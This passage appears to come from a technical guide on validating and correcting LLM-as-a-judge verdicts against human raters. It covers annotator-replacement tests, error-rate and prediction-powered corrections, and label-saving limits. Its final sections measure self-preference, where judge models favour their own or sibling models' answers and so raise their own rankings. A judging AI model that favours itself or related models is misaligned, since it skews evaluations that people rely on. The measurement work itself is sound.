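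Weighting judges by accuracy changed almost nothing because their accuracies were too similar. On MNLI they ranged from 64% to 72%, so the best four judges together still carried less weight than the other five. Dawid-Skene assumes that judges err independently, so judges that make the same mistakes look reliable because they agree with one another. EigenBench's weights carry a similar risk.

Kohli's conclusion that no weighting can extract a third independent vote from such a panel goes too far. Kohli also expects CARE to face this limit, but didn't test it. The figure of two effective votes applies to a panel whose judges all count equally, and a method that detects overlapping mistakes can make use of them. For example, if one judge scores almost entirely on length, its scores can help remove the effect of length from the other judges' scores. The gain on RewardBench suggests that this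 sometimes works, but the loss on AlphaNLI shows that it can easily fail.

A builder with human labels can try such weights and compare the result with the best single judge on held-out items. Without labels, it is safer to give each judge an equal vote, cap each company's share of the votes, and compute confidence intervals by resampling dilemmas. If the order of two models depends on whether the builder uses the majority vote, the rounded mean or every individual vote, the benchmark should list them as tied.

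## Testing whether judges can replace human raters

Once a builder has chosen the judges and a counting rule, the results still need checking against people. In a validation study, people and the model judge mark the same items, and the builder compares their verdicts. Such a study can support three claims:

- Same verdicts: on a given dilemma, the judge picks the reply that people pick. This matters if the judge will choose which reply a user sees.
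- Same ranking: the judge puts the models in the order that people would. This is enough for a leaderboard.
- Same spread of opinion: where people split 60/40, the judge's output shows a 60/40 split.

A judge can meet one of these standards and fail another. A judge that always picks the majority's choice doesn't show how much people disagree, and one that agrees with people on most comparisons can still rank the models wrongly. Suppose people prefer model X to model Y on 52 of 100 dilemmas, and a judge agrees with them on 90. If the judge picks Y in all ten disagreements, it prefers Y on 58 dilemmas and ranks Y above X.

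### Designing the study

The raters should be the people whose judgement the model will replace. Calderon and colleagues recommend experts wherever possible, which suits medical images. But a builder who wants to know which replies to Sarah readers prefer should recruit readers. Calderon and colleagues also warn that a model can look good next to careless or unqualified raters, so a study should report who the raters were, how they were trained and how well they agreed with one another.

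Attention checks should catch careless raters without excluding those who hold unusual opinions. A builder can repeat a few pairs with the replies swapped, or include a plainly bad reply, such as one telling Sarah to forget about it. Dropping raters who often disagree with the majority would raise agreement by removing minority opinions. The builder should write down the rule for excluding raters before looking at the judge's verdicts.

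The number of raters and items depends on the claim. The builder should also decide in advance what result would count as failure. The thresholds below are examples, and the costs again assume three minutes per choice and €9 an hour:

| Claim | Human data | The judge fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdicts | Three raters on each of 200 pairs (€270) | It doesn't pass a replacement test, such as the two described below |
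| Same ranking | Votes on as many models as the budget allows | The 95% interval for the rank correlation extends below 0.7 |
| Same spread | Ten raters on each of 200 pairs (€900) | Its estimated percentages are no closer to people's than a guess of 50% for every pair |

To check that the study is informative, the builder should also put a few dummy judges through the same analysis, such as one that picks at random and one that always picks the longer reply. If the random judge passes, the study can't justify using any judge.

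### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon and colleagues designed their test for a researcher who could either hire another person or use a model. It works as follows:

1. At least three people and the model mark the same items.
2. The researcher leaves out one person. For each item, the researcher calculates what share of the remaining people agree with the model and what share agree with the person left out.
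3. The model scores a point on every item where its share is at least as high as the person's. The person scores in the same way, so both get a point for a tie.
4. The researcher subtracts an allowance from the person's average score, because human work costs more. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.2 for experts. The model wins if its average score is significantly higher than what remains.
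5. The researcher repeats this for each person and corrects for the number of tests.
6. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

For step 4, let d be the person's average score minus the model's, s the standard deviation of that difference across items, and n the number of items. The test statistic is:

t = (d − allowance) / (s / √n)

Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla each choose between two replies to each of 100 dilemmas. All three agree on 60 dilemmas, and the model makes the same choice as them on 50 of those. On the other 40, one rater disagrees with the other two. Anna disagrees on 18, and the model matches Ben and Carla on 14 of those. Ben disagrees on 14, and the model matches Anna and Carla on 10. Carla disagrees on 8, and the model matches Anna and Ben on 4.

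When the researcher leaves out Anna, the model does better than her on the 14 dilemmas where it agreed with Ben and Carla and she did not. Anna does better on the 10 where the model did not choose the reply that all three raters chose. They tie on the remaining 76, either because they chose the same reply or because Ben and Carla disagreed. The difference d is (10 − 14)/100 = −0.04, with a standard error of 0.049. With an allowance of 0.1, t is (−0.04 − 0.1)/0.049, or about −2.9, which gives a p-value of 0.003.

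| Left out | Person better | Model better | Tie | p-value | Must not exceed | Model wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10 | 14 | 76 | 0.003 | 0.009 | Yes |
| Ben | 10 | 10 | 80 | 0.014 | 0.018 | Yes |
| Carla | 10 | 4 | 86 | 0.14 | 0.027 | No |

The limits in the sixth column come from the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure, which keeps the expected share of wins that are false at or below 5%. It is stricter than testing each p-value against 0.05, because running three tests raises the chance of at least one false win. The model wins against two of the three raters, a winning rate of 0.67, and passes.

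The result depends heavily on the allowance. With no allowance, the model would beat none of the three human raters, and with an allowance of 0.2 it would beat all three. A researcher who sets the allowance after seeing the data can therefore choose the result.

Calderon and colleagues compare judges by their average score, which is 0.90 for the model here. Most of that score comes from ties. The model did strictly better than the person left out on only 4% to 14% of the dilemmas.

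### Which tasks the models passed

Calderon and colleagues applied the test to ten datasets with six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, two versions of Gemini 1.5, and small Llama and Mistral models. These are the results with a plain prompt (the Llama and Mistral models couldn't process images):

| Task | Models that passed |
|---|---|
| Guessing the star rating of a restaurant review | 6 of 6 |
| Judging what a review says about food, service, noise and ambience | 5 of 6 |
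| Answering yes/no questions about how climate articles frame the subject | 5 of 6 |
| Scoring features of skin lesions in photographs | 2 of 4 |
| Judging emotional support for queer teenagers | 2 of 6 |
| Naming the relation between two words | 2 of 6 |
| Rating the quality of prompts | 2 of 6 |
| Describing abstract shapes | 1 of 4 |
| Choosing the better answer in MT-Bench | 0 of 6 |
| Rating summaries | 0 of 6 |

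The models did best on tasks where the text largely determines the answer. Adding four labelled examples to the prompt let two models pass the test on summaries, but asking for step-by-step reasoning often made results worse.

The emotional support dataset is the closest to Sarah's dilemma. Raters answered ten questions about each reply. All the models passed the test on the question of whether a reply was sensitive, but none passed it on four of the other questions. Calderon and colleagues note that the models often did poorly on questions that required emotional intelligence or an understanding of context.

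The MT-Bench result seems to conflict with the 2023 finding that GPT-4 agreed with people as often as they agreed with one another. In the newer test, GPT-4o matched the majority on 68% of items, and two people agreed on 66%. But most items had only two raters, so leaving one out usually meant comparing the model and that person with a single other rater. With so little data, a model can fail the test even if it is no worse than a person.

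### A test for raters who share few items

The Alternative Annotator Test needs the same people to label many of the same items, but online studies often spread the work over a large crowd, and many published datasets don't identify the raters. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a version that needs only several human labels for each item. Three of the researchers also created the earlier test.

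The AltRA-Test repeats the following steps, 300 times in the main experiments:

1. It draws a new set of items at random from the original ones, with repeats allowed.
2. For each item, it draws three human labels, then makes a copy of this trio in which the model's label replaces one of them at random.
3. It measures agreement among the all-human trios and among the mixed trios, using Krippendorff's alpha. Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance, but it can handle more than two raters.

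The model passes if the mixed trios' agreement stays within a set margin of the human trios' in at least 95% of the rounds. With three labels per item, the default is:

margin = 0.1 × (1 − human agreement)

If human agreement is 0.40, the margin is 0.06, so agreement in the mixed trios may fall as low as 0.34. If human agreement is 0.80, the margin is only 0.02. For panels of more than three, the researchers shrink the margin, because replacing one label in ten changes agreement less than replacing one in three.

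Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets: 12 of text, five of images, two of audio and one of video. When the models reasoned before answering, they passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. With the best prompt for each combination, they passed in 95, or 47%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets.

The results depended more on the task than on the model. Every model passed on restaurant ratings, but none passed on rating how persuasive an argument was, how severe hate speech was or how lonely a writer was. On persuasion, human agreement was 0.31, and replacing one of the three human labels with a model's lowered it to 0.27 at best. That average drop of 0.04 was within the margin of 0.07, but the model failed because the drop exceeded the margin in more than 5% of the rounds.

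One image dataset had known correct answers, so the researchers could check whether the test accepted the right models. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

### How many items, and how the tests compare

The finding that about 100 items often suffice comes partly from simulations with known right answers. A model that made fewer mistakes than people passed 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% with 200. A model that made more mistakes than people passed less than 5% of the time. On the real datasets, models that passed with 300 items needed an average of 115 to pass.

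Those simulations used four possible labels. With two labels, a better model passed only 82% of the time even with 200 items, because people agree more often by chance, which makes a real difference harder to see. A builder whose raters choose between two replies should therefore plan for at least 200 pairs.

Omar and colleagues also simulated two earlier tests, the Alternative Annotator Test and the Statistical Turing Test. The latter checks whether a model is indistinguishable from a human rater. When the tests were set to wrongly accept worse models equally often, the AltRA-Test accepted more of the better models, especially when there were few items. It uses all the labels together, while the older tests split them by rater.

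It's less clear which test works better on real data. The AltRA-Test and the older Alternative Annotator Test could both be used on nine of the datasets, where they gave the same result in 68 of 94 cases. Similar numbers of models passed each test, 44 and 42. But on a dataset about irony, nine models passed the AltRA-Test and none passed the older test, while on one about the safety of chatbot conversations, four passed the AltRA-Test and nine passed the older test. Neither dataset has right answers that could show which test was wrong. A builder should choose one test before collecting data, since running both and reporting the more favorable result would make it easier to pass.

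### When people hardly agree

Both tests compare a model with a typical person, a standard that is easy to meet when people hardly agree with one another. Suppose people split 60/40 on every pair of replies, and a judge chooses by tossing a coin. The judge agrees with a person 50% of the time, and two people agree with each other 52% of the time. People in the council's human study also agreed 52% of the time, on the most likely reading of its results.

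All three raters would agree on 28% of the pairs, and the other two would agree with each other but not with Anna on 24%. When all three agree, the coin gives a different answer half the time, so Anna does better than the coin on 14% of pairs. When only Anna disagrees, the coin matches the other two half the time, so it does better than Anna on 12%. Her lead is only two percentage points, well within the allowance for the cost of human raters.

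With three similar raters and two options, this lead always equals the rate at which two people agree minus 50 percentage points. The table gives the approximate chance that the coin passes the Alternative Annotator Test when people agree 52% of the time:

| Allowance | 100 pairs | 300 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (crowd workers) | 25% | 75% |
| 0.2 (experts) | 95% | Nearly 100% |

Calderon and colleagues expect models to fail more often when people disagree, because disagreement makes the comparisons noisy. That is true in a small study, but a larger one removes the noise while the allowance stays the same. When human agreement is low, they advise using more items and an allowance below 0.1. An allowance of 0.01 would make the coin fail the test here, but a judge exactly as good as a human rater would then need about 20,000 pairs for an 80% chance of beating any one rater. Using eleven raters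 per pair instead of three would increase a rater's lead over the coin only to about five points.

The AltRA-Test has the same weakness, though it is harder to fool. Agreement of 52% between two options corresponds to an alpha of about 0.04, which gives a margin of 0.096. Putting a coin in place of one rater lowers alpha by only about 0.03. Omar and colleagues simulated judges that voted at random, and their results fit this calculation:

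| Human agreement (alpha) | Random judge passed |
|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 62% to 92% of runs |
| 0.05 to 0.1 | 6% to 12% |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | Never |

With unlimited items, a judge that answered by coin flip would pass the AltRA-Test whenever two people agreed less than about 57% of the time. For the Alternative Annotator Test, the limit is 60% with an allowance of 0.1 and 70% with an allowance of 0.2.

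The problem also appears in a real dataset where people rated the quality of synthetic speech. Human agreement was 0.05. All seven models passed the AltRA-Test with their best prompts, and six passed the Alternative Annotator Test.

Omar and colleagues recommend using their test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, which means about 60% raw agreement when two options are chosen equally often. Most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs fall below this threshold. The council's human study does too, so neither test could show that the council's judges can replace people on single dilemmas. The builder could keep only the pairs on which people agree, but then the test would cover only the easy cases. It makes more sense to test either the spread of opinion or the ranking, where weak preferences add up over many dilemmas.

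### When raters could accept either answer

Agreement may be low because raters hold strong opposing views, or because many think either choice is reasonable and pick one only because the form requires it. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) examined the second situation in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. They call an item indeterminate if more than one rating can be correct. They compared forced choices, where raters pick one option, with response sets, where raters mark every option they consider reasonable.

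Forcing raters to pick one reply can lead a builder to select the wrong judge. Suppose reply A is clearly better in 50 pairs. Another 50 pairs are open: 30% of raters would accept only A, 10% would accept only B, and 60% would accept either. When forced to choose, that 60% all pick A, perhaps because it is more cautious. Judge X picks A in all the open pairs but gets ten of the clear ones wrong. Judge Y gets every clear pair right but picks B in all the open ones.

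| | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the majority's forced choice | 90 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Picks a winner that most raters would accept | 90 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

Forced choices favour X, although Y never picks a winner that most people would reject. Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models on 11 real rating tasks and found that judges selected using forced choices performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets.

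An earlier version of their paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, includes a case study on toxic comments. The researchers could recover three categories from the published ratings: "very toxic", "toxic" and a last one that merges "not toxic" with "hard to say". Nobody knows how many people in that last category would also have accepted "toxic", so the researchers tried several assumptions. They then measured how often each judge made the same decision as people about whether to allow a comment:

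| Share of the last category who would also accept "toxic" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 6% |
| 20% | 68% | 52% |
| 30% | 55% | 84% |
| 40% | 42% | 100% |

Ranking judges by agreement with the majority's forced choice selected Claude under every assumption. Mistral's figures are as expected of a judge that marks nearly everything as toxic, so its success at the bottom of the table may be due more to the assumption than to its judgement. The raters' original answers can't show which row is right. Guerdan and colleagues proved that response sets can't be recovered from forced choices unless the options already cover every possible set, for instance by including "either is reasonable".

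In their simulations, collecting three ratings per item instead of one improved the selection of a judge more than any other change they tested. Forced-choice questions usually affected that selection more than raters' careless mistakes did, even when 30% of ratings were wrong. On a small budget, more raters and a better answer form are therefore worth paying for before elaborate attention checks.

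The council's human raters also had to pick a winner, so their 52% agreement doesn't show whether they held opposing views or mostly found the replies about equally good. In a new study, raters could say whether A, B or either would be a reasonable winner. This differs from allowing a tie, because a rater may think one reply to Sarah is better but that a sensible person could prefer the other.

### Testing the spread of opinion

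Passing either replacement test is weak evidence that a judge represents minority views. Calderon and colleagues proved that, on tasks with fixed categories, the ideal judge for their test always gives the majority's answer. They suggest giving more weight to certain raters or labels when minority views matter, for example when only one member of a targeted group recognises a comment as offensive. Whoever chooses the weights then has to justify them.

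Omar and colleagues propose two variants of the AltRA-Test. In the first, a model also fails if it raises agreement by more than the margin, because that would make people seem to agree more than they do. This variant needs far more data. In simulations with 300 items, a model exactly as error-prone as people passed only 52% of the time.

The second variant repeats the test within groups of raters. Omar and colleagues tried it on a dataset in which 123 people judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. They divided the raters into 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed with all the raters together, but only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra failed only among the 22 Latinx raters, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed in that group and two others. All these failures were by small margins, and with 13 tests per model, some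 could be due to chance.

The passes are weaker evidence than they seem, because agreement among raters fell below the researchers' own minimum of 0.2 in eight of the 13 groups. Latinx raters agreed with one another the most, at 0.25, so an uninformative judge would find their group the hardest to pass. Builders who use this variant should recruit enough people from each group and check how well they agree before treating a pass as evidence that the judge represents them.

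## Correcting model verdicts with a small human sample

A model judge that fails a replacement test can still help. The builder lets it judge all the comparisons, asks people to judge a random sample, and uses the sample to measure the judge's errors and correct the total.

Suppose a judge compares models A and B on 1,000 dilemmas and picks A in 55% of them. People vote on another 200 dilemmas, drawn at random from the same collection, and the judge votes on those too:

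| | Judge picks A | Judge picks B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People prefer A | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| People prefer B | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 110 | 90 | 200 |

### Correcting for the judge's error rates

The judge finds 80% of A's true wins and 70% of its true losses, so it counts the other 30% of losses as wins. If A's true win rate is w, the judge will report 0.80w + 0.30(1 − w). Solving for w gives the general formula:

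true win rate = (reported rate + share of losses found − 1) / (share of wins found + share of losses found − 1)

A's corrected win rate is (0.55 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.25/0.50, or 50%, so its apparent lead came entirely from the judge's errors. This judge's raw figure is right only when the true rate is 60%. It would be 45% for a model that truly wins 30% of the time, and 70% for one that wins 80%.

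Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model judges and add a confidence interval. Let r be the reported rate, f and l the shares of wins and losses found, n the number of comparisons seen only by the judge, and m₁ and m₀ the numbers of true wins and losses in the human sample. Apart from a small adjustment for small samples, the standard error is:

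√( r(1 − r)/n + w² × f(1 − f)/m₁ + (1 − w)² × l(1 − l)/m₀ ) / (f + l − 1)

The 1,000 raw verdicts have a margin of error of 3.1 points, so without correction the interval would be 52% to 58% and A would appear to be the winner. The correction divides by 0.5, which doubles the margin to 6.2 points. Uncertainty about the two error rates raises it further to 13.4 points, so the corrected interval runs from 37% to 63%. Even unlimited extra verdicts from the judge would reduce the margin only to about 12 points. If the judge guessed at random, the divisor would be zero and no correction would be possible.

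The 200 human votes alone give 50% with a margin of 6.9 points, so this correction is worse than ignoring the judge. It uses the human sample only to estimate the judge's error rates, not as direct evidence of how often A wins. Lee and colleagues derived the condition under which the correction beats human votes alone. In an even contest, a judge that is equally accurate on wins and losses must correctly identify more than 85.4% of each. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, when estimating GPT-4's win rate.

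The correction can also spoil a ranking that was already right. Lee and colleagues ranked six models on Chatbot Arena, using human votes on a random 10% of the pairs to estimate each judge's error rates. They repeated this 100 times and counted how often the ranking matched the human one exactly:

| Judge | Raw verdicts | Corrected verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7% | 40% |
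| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1, with human votes on 40% of pairs | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1's raw verdicts had little bias to remove, so with few human votes the correction mostly added noise.

### Prediction-powered inference

A different correction makes direct use of the human votes. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from the average model verdict and add the average difference between people and the model on the human sample:

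estimate = judge's average + average of (human vote − judge's vote)

A vote for A counts as 1 and a vote for B as 0. In the sample of 200, people gave A 100 votes and the judge gave it 110, so the average difference (human minus judge) is −10/200, or −5 points. The corrected estimate is 55% − 5 points = 50%. This estimate is unbiased even if the judge is poor, and calculating it doesn't require knowing why the judge errs.

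A poor judge can still make the estimate less precise. In the example, the margin is 7.6 points, again wider than with people alone. A later version, called PPI++, fixes this by choosing how much weight to give the judge:

estimate = people's average + λ × (judge's average on the 1,000 − judge's average on the 200)

With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. The best value here is 0.42:

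| Method | Estimate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 55% | 3.1 points, around a biased figure |
| Error-rate correction | 50% | 13.4 points |
| People alone | 50% | 6.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 50% | 7.6 points |
| PPI++ | 50% | 6.2 points |

With PPI++, the 200 human votes are as informative as about 253 would be without the judge. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proved that the original prediction-powered method is always more precise than the error-rate correction in large samples, and that for two-way verdicts no method of this kind can be more precise than PPI++ with the best λ.

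Both results assume that the human sample comes from the same collection as the other comparisons. Lee and colleagues prefer the error-rate correction because it can still work when the two differ in some ways. Suppose the builder reuses 200 old votes from a test in which A won 75% of the time. The judge would have reported 67.5% in that test, so prediction-powered inference would add 7.5 points to the judge's 55% in the new test and give 62.5%. The error-rate correction would still give 50%, provided the judge's error rates hadn't changed. But judges make more mistakes when the replies are closer in quality, so the rates may well change on a subjective task, and fresh votes on a random sample are safer.

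The human votes must also be separate from those used to choose or tune the judge. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that the method is valid only if the predictions don't depend on the data used to correct them. A judge will look better on pairs that helped to select it, so the correction will be too small. The sample can't be tiny either. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) used at least 200 expert labels because the methods became unstable with fewer.

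### The factor-of-two limit

In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved that when the judge is no better than the model it evaluates, correcting its verdicts with a human sample can save at most half of the human labels. "No better" means that the judge agrees with people at least 50% of the time, but at a rate no higher than the model's true score. The result applies to any unbiased estimate based on two-way verdicts and a random human sample.

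Suppose 90 of a model's 100 replies to people in distress are acceptable, and a judge makes ten mistakes in marking them. The most helpful judge with that many mistakes flags all ten bad replies and ten good ones. People then need to settle only which of the 20 flagged replies are bad, but the flag doesn't distinguish them. Without the judge, each human label has a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. With the judge, the remaining variance is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05, so each label is as informative as 0.09/0.05 = 1.8 labels without the judge. If the model and the judge each fail once in 100, the figure is 1.98. As both failure rates fall together, it approaches two but never exceeds it.

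High agreement with people doesn't guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of human labels needed. A judge that passes 90% of these replies at random agrees with people 82% of the time and reports the right average, but its verdicts save no labels. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could save more, with each human label giving as much precision as up to four would without the judge.

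In practice, the savings in human labels are usually smaller than the limit. When Dorner and colleagues used GPT-4's MT-Bench verdicts, the savings factor stayed below two for all six models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, it exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting a judge give probabilities instead of a right-or-wrong verdict helped somewhat, but the factor stayed below two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5. *The RAT* (2026), a study of systems that search documents before answering, likewise found that many verdicts from a judge with a lot of false positives could not replace even a modest number of human labels.

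### What the limit means for a council

A council's members judge their equals, which sounds like exactly the case the theorem covers. But in a close contest each side wins about half the time, and any useful judge agrees with people more often than that. The condition for the factor of two therefore fails, and a very good judge could save more than half of the labels. A more general result from the same paper still applies:

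largest possible factor = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. If each side wins half the time and the judge errs equally often in both directions, ρ is twice the agreement rate minus 1:

| Judge agrees with a human vote | 100 human votes do the work of at most |
|---|---|
| 54% | 101 |
| 66% | 111 |
| 75% | 133 |
| 85% | 196 |
| 90% | 278 |

The Language Model Council's majority verdict agreed with a human rater 54.2% of the time, on the most likely reading of the paper. Adding its verdicts would therefore have made each human vote only about 1% more informative. Measuring a win rate near 50% to within five points takes 384 human votes, which cost about €173 at the rates assumed earlier. Using the council's verdicts as well would reduce that to about 381 votes.

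This is compatible with the council's rank correlation of 0.92 with people, because the correction assumes nothing about the judge. If a judge's bias adds the same number of points to every contestant's score, the raw ranking is right without correction. The council's biases may have been similar enough across the nine models for this to happen, but only human votes on each contestant can confirm it. Dorner and colleagues show that even with 85% agreement, two models' true scores must differ by more than 30 points to guarantee that the raw order is right.

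A builder can correct a panel's pooled verdict the same way as a single judge's. The verdict can be the share of judges who chose A, such as 0.7 if 14 of 20 did. A panel won't need many fewer human ratings than a single judge would if its judges make the same mistakes, as Kohli's nine did.

### What counts as the true verdict

All these corrections treat the human verdict as the truth, so the number of human labels they save depends on what the builder chooses to estimate. Where people split 60/40, a judge that always sides with the majority matches only 60% of individual votes. If the target is the share of votes that A wins, combining the judge's verdicts with 100 human votes gives an estimate no more precise than 104 human votes alone would. If the target is the majority's choice, the judge is always right, but the human labels are unreliable because a group of eleven raters will pick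 the wrong side about a quarter of the time.

Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or have a rule for settling disagreements, but suggest that a subjective task may need the distribution of human judgements as its target. The choice of target affects the size of an error. In an example from Li, Yu and Li, people split 60/30/10 over three labels. If the target is the majority's label, a judge that picks the second label is as wrong as one that picks the third, although three times as many people chose the second.

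For a leaderboard, the easiest quantity to estimate is usually a model's average share of human votes across dilemmas. One person's vote on each of 200 dilemmas is enough, and gives a more precise estimate than ten votes on each of 20. The judge can estimate the percentage of people who would vote for the model on each dilemma instead of picking a winner, and prediction-powered inference will use the human votes to correct the average of those estimates.

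None of these methods corrects individual verdicts. If a judge overstates A's win rate by five points, the builder can subtract five points from that rate but still doesn't know whether people would prefer A's reply to Sarah or the other one.

### A separate correction for each contestant

A judge's error rates can differ between contestants, for instance because one writes in a style the judge likes. Suppose X and Y each truly win half of their comparisons with the reference model:

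| | Wins found | Losses found | Reported win rate | After a shared correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 60% | 65% | 70% |
| Y | 70% | 80% | 45% | 30% |

The shared correction uses the average accuracy rates, 80% and 70%, so it divides by 0.5 and doubles a false gap of 20 points to 40. Correcting each model with its own accuracy rates would give 50% for both.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem in real data. Two judges marked the answers of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions with known answers. Gemma was truly 4.8 points more accurate, but both judges were much worse at marking its answers. These are the results with Mistral Large as the judge:

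| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Shared error-rate correction | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate error-rate corrections | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference (PPI++) | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The shared error-rate correction made a wrong result look even more certain. Separate corrections removed the false certainty but gave an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ identified the better model, but it overstated the lead and produced an interval that did not contain the true value.

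Fiedler recommends adding the two shares and subtracting 1 for each contestant, then comparing the results before using the same correction for all of them. A large difference is a clear warning against a shared correction, but a small one is little evidence that sharing is safe. In the example of X and Y, the value is 0.5 for both models and the shared correction still fails, so a builder should compare the two error rates separately. On maths questions, Fiedler found no clear difference in this value, yet the shared correction still gave one of two almost equal models a false lead.

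*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a method that can use different error rates for different groups of outputs. Any such method needs human labels from every group. The builder needs a separate sample for each contestant even to find out whether the judge favours particular models. For a council of 20 with one reference model, 200 votes on each of the other 19 contestants come to 3,800 votes and cost €1,710. Using the same dilemmas for all contestants makes their scores easier to compare.

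### What to report

Fiedler's checklist for studies that use model judges asks whether the results are raw or corrected, and how. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) also asks researchers to say whether the model judged other models' outputs or labelled other text. For a benchmark on a subjective task, the report should include:

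- the target, such as the share of individual votes or the majority's choice, and who the human raters were
- how the builder drew the human sample, how many votes each contestant received, and whether any of those votes helped to choose or tune the judge
- the raw result, the corrected result and the result from human votes alone, with the name of the correction
- the judge's two error rates for each contestant, with confidence intervals
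- which sources of uncertainty the final interval covers: the choice of dilemmas, the human sample, repeated runs of the judge, or all three

If the error rates are high or differ between contestants, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than picking the method that gives the most favourable result. For models A and B, an evaluator could report that the judge chose A in 55% of 1,000 comparisons, that the corrected figure is 50%, plus or minus six points, and that there is no evidence that people prefer either model.

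## Measuring favour towards a judge's own and related models

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers more than their quality explains. A council member that does this improves its own place in the ranking. Counting how often a judge picks its own answer is easy, but measuring self-preference also requires estimating how often it should have done so, which is much harder.

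### Self-grading in the council

For each model, Zhao and colleagues took the score it gave its own answers and subtracted the council's score for them. The result was positive for 12 of the 20 models, negative for six and zero for two. These are the largest differences in each direction, with those of GPT-4o and Mistral Large, in points out of 100:

| Judge | Council's score | Own score minus council's, all verdicts | The same, consistent verdicts only |
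|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 30.0 | +21 | +55 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11.6 | +14 | −2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 45.1 | +11 | +24 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 42.5 | +11 | +24 |
| GPT-4o | 59.2 | +8 | +13 |
| Mistral Large | 33.9 | −7 | −7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 50.1 | −8 | 0 |
| Command R | 34.7 | −8 | −10 |
| Average judge | | +3 | +7 |

Position bias probably explains Gemini 1.5 Pro's 14-point advantage under its own judging. Verdicts that change with the order of the answers pull every score towards 50, so an inconsistent judge overrates any weak contestant, including itself. Counting only consistent verdicts removes this effect, and Gemini's advantage disappears. Llama 3 8B's advantage grows, but it was consistent in only 26% of comparisons, so the figure of 55 may be based on about 26 dilemmas.

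Most of the other differences are small. A single judge's score for a model has a margin of error of about seven points, and about half of the 20 differences are smaller than that. If each of the 18 models with a non-zero difference were equally likely to favour or disfavour itself, 12 or more would favour themselves about 12% of the time.

The measure also ignores how leniently a judge scores the other contestants. Claude 3 Sonnet scored only one contestant, Qwen-1.5-110B, below the council's score, while Mistral Large scored 15 of the 20 below it. A fairer measure subtracts this leniency. If a judge gives itself ten points more than the council does, and gives the other contestants six points more on average, its self-preference is four points.

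### What removing a model's own vote can show

When Zhao and colleagues removed the self-graded comparisons, the ranking stayed much the same, and they concluded that the council neutralises self-preference. But each model's own vote is only one of 20, so removing it has little effect even when a judge strongly favours itself. Llama 3 8B gave itself about 51, while the council gave it 30.0. If the council's score were a simple average, removing that vote would lower it to (20 × 30.0 − 51)/19 = 28.9, and the model would drop only one place, below Mistral Medium at 29.3. If every judge overrated itself by ten points, removing all the self-votes would lower every score by about half a point and leave the order unchanged.

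Removing self-votes therefore shows that a large council dilutes self-preference, but not that the judges are impartial, because their votes on sibling and rival models still count. Suppose a company has four models on the council and each gives the other three ten extra points. Without self-votes, each model still gains 30/19, or about 1.6 points. Eight of the 19 gaps between adjacent models in the council's ranking are smaller than that.

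Qwen-1.5-32B was the reference model, so all 3,800 of its verdicts compared another model's answer with its own. If it favoured itself, it would lower all the other contestants' scores together, which might not change their order. The scoring fixes the reference model at 50, so its own difference is zero whether or not it favoured itself.

### Recognising one's own text

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng suggested in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) that models may favour their own text because they recognise it. They had models compare summaries of news articles and found that the better a model was at recognising its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them.

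This link doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. A model's distinctive style may make its text easier to recognise, and the model may also favour that style, whoever wrote the text. Wataoka and colleagues proposed a related explanation in 2024, that judges favour text that is predictable to them, as a model's own text usually is.

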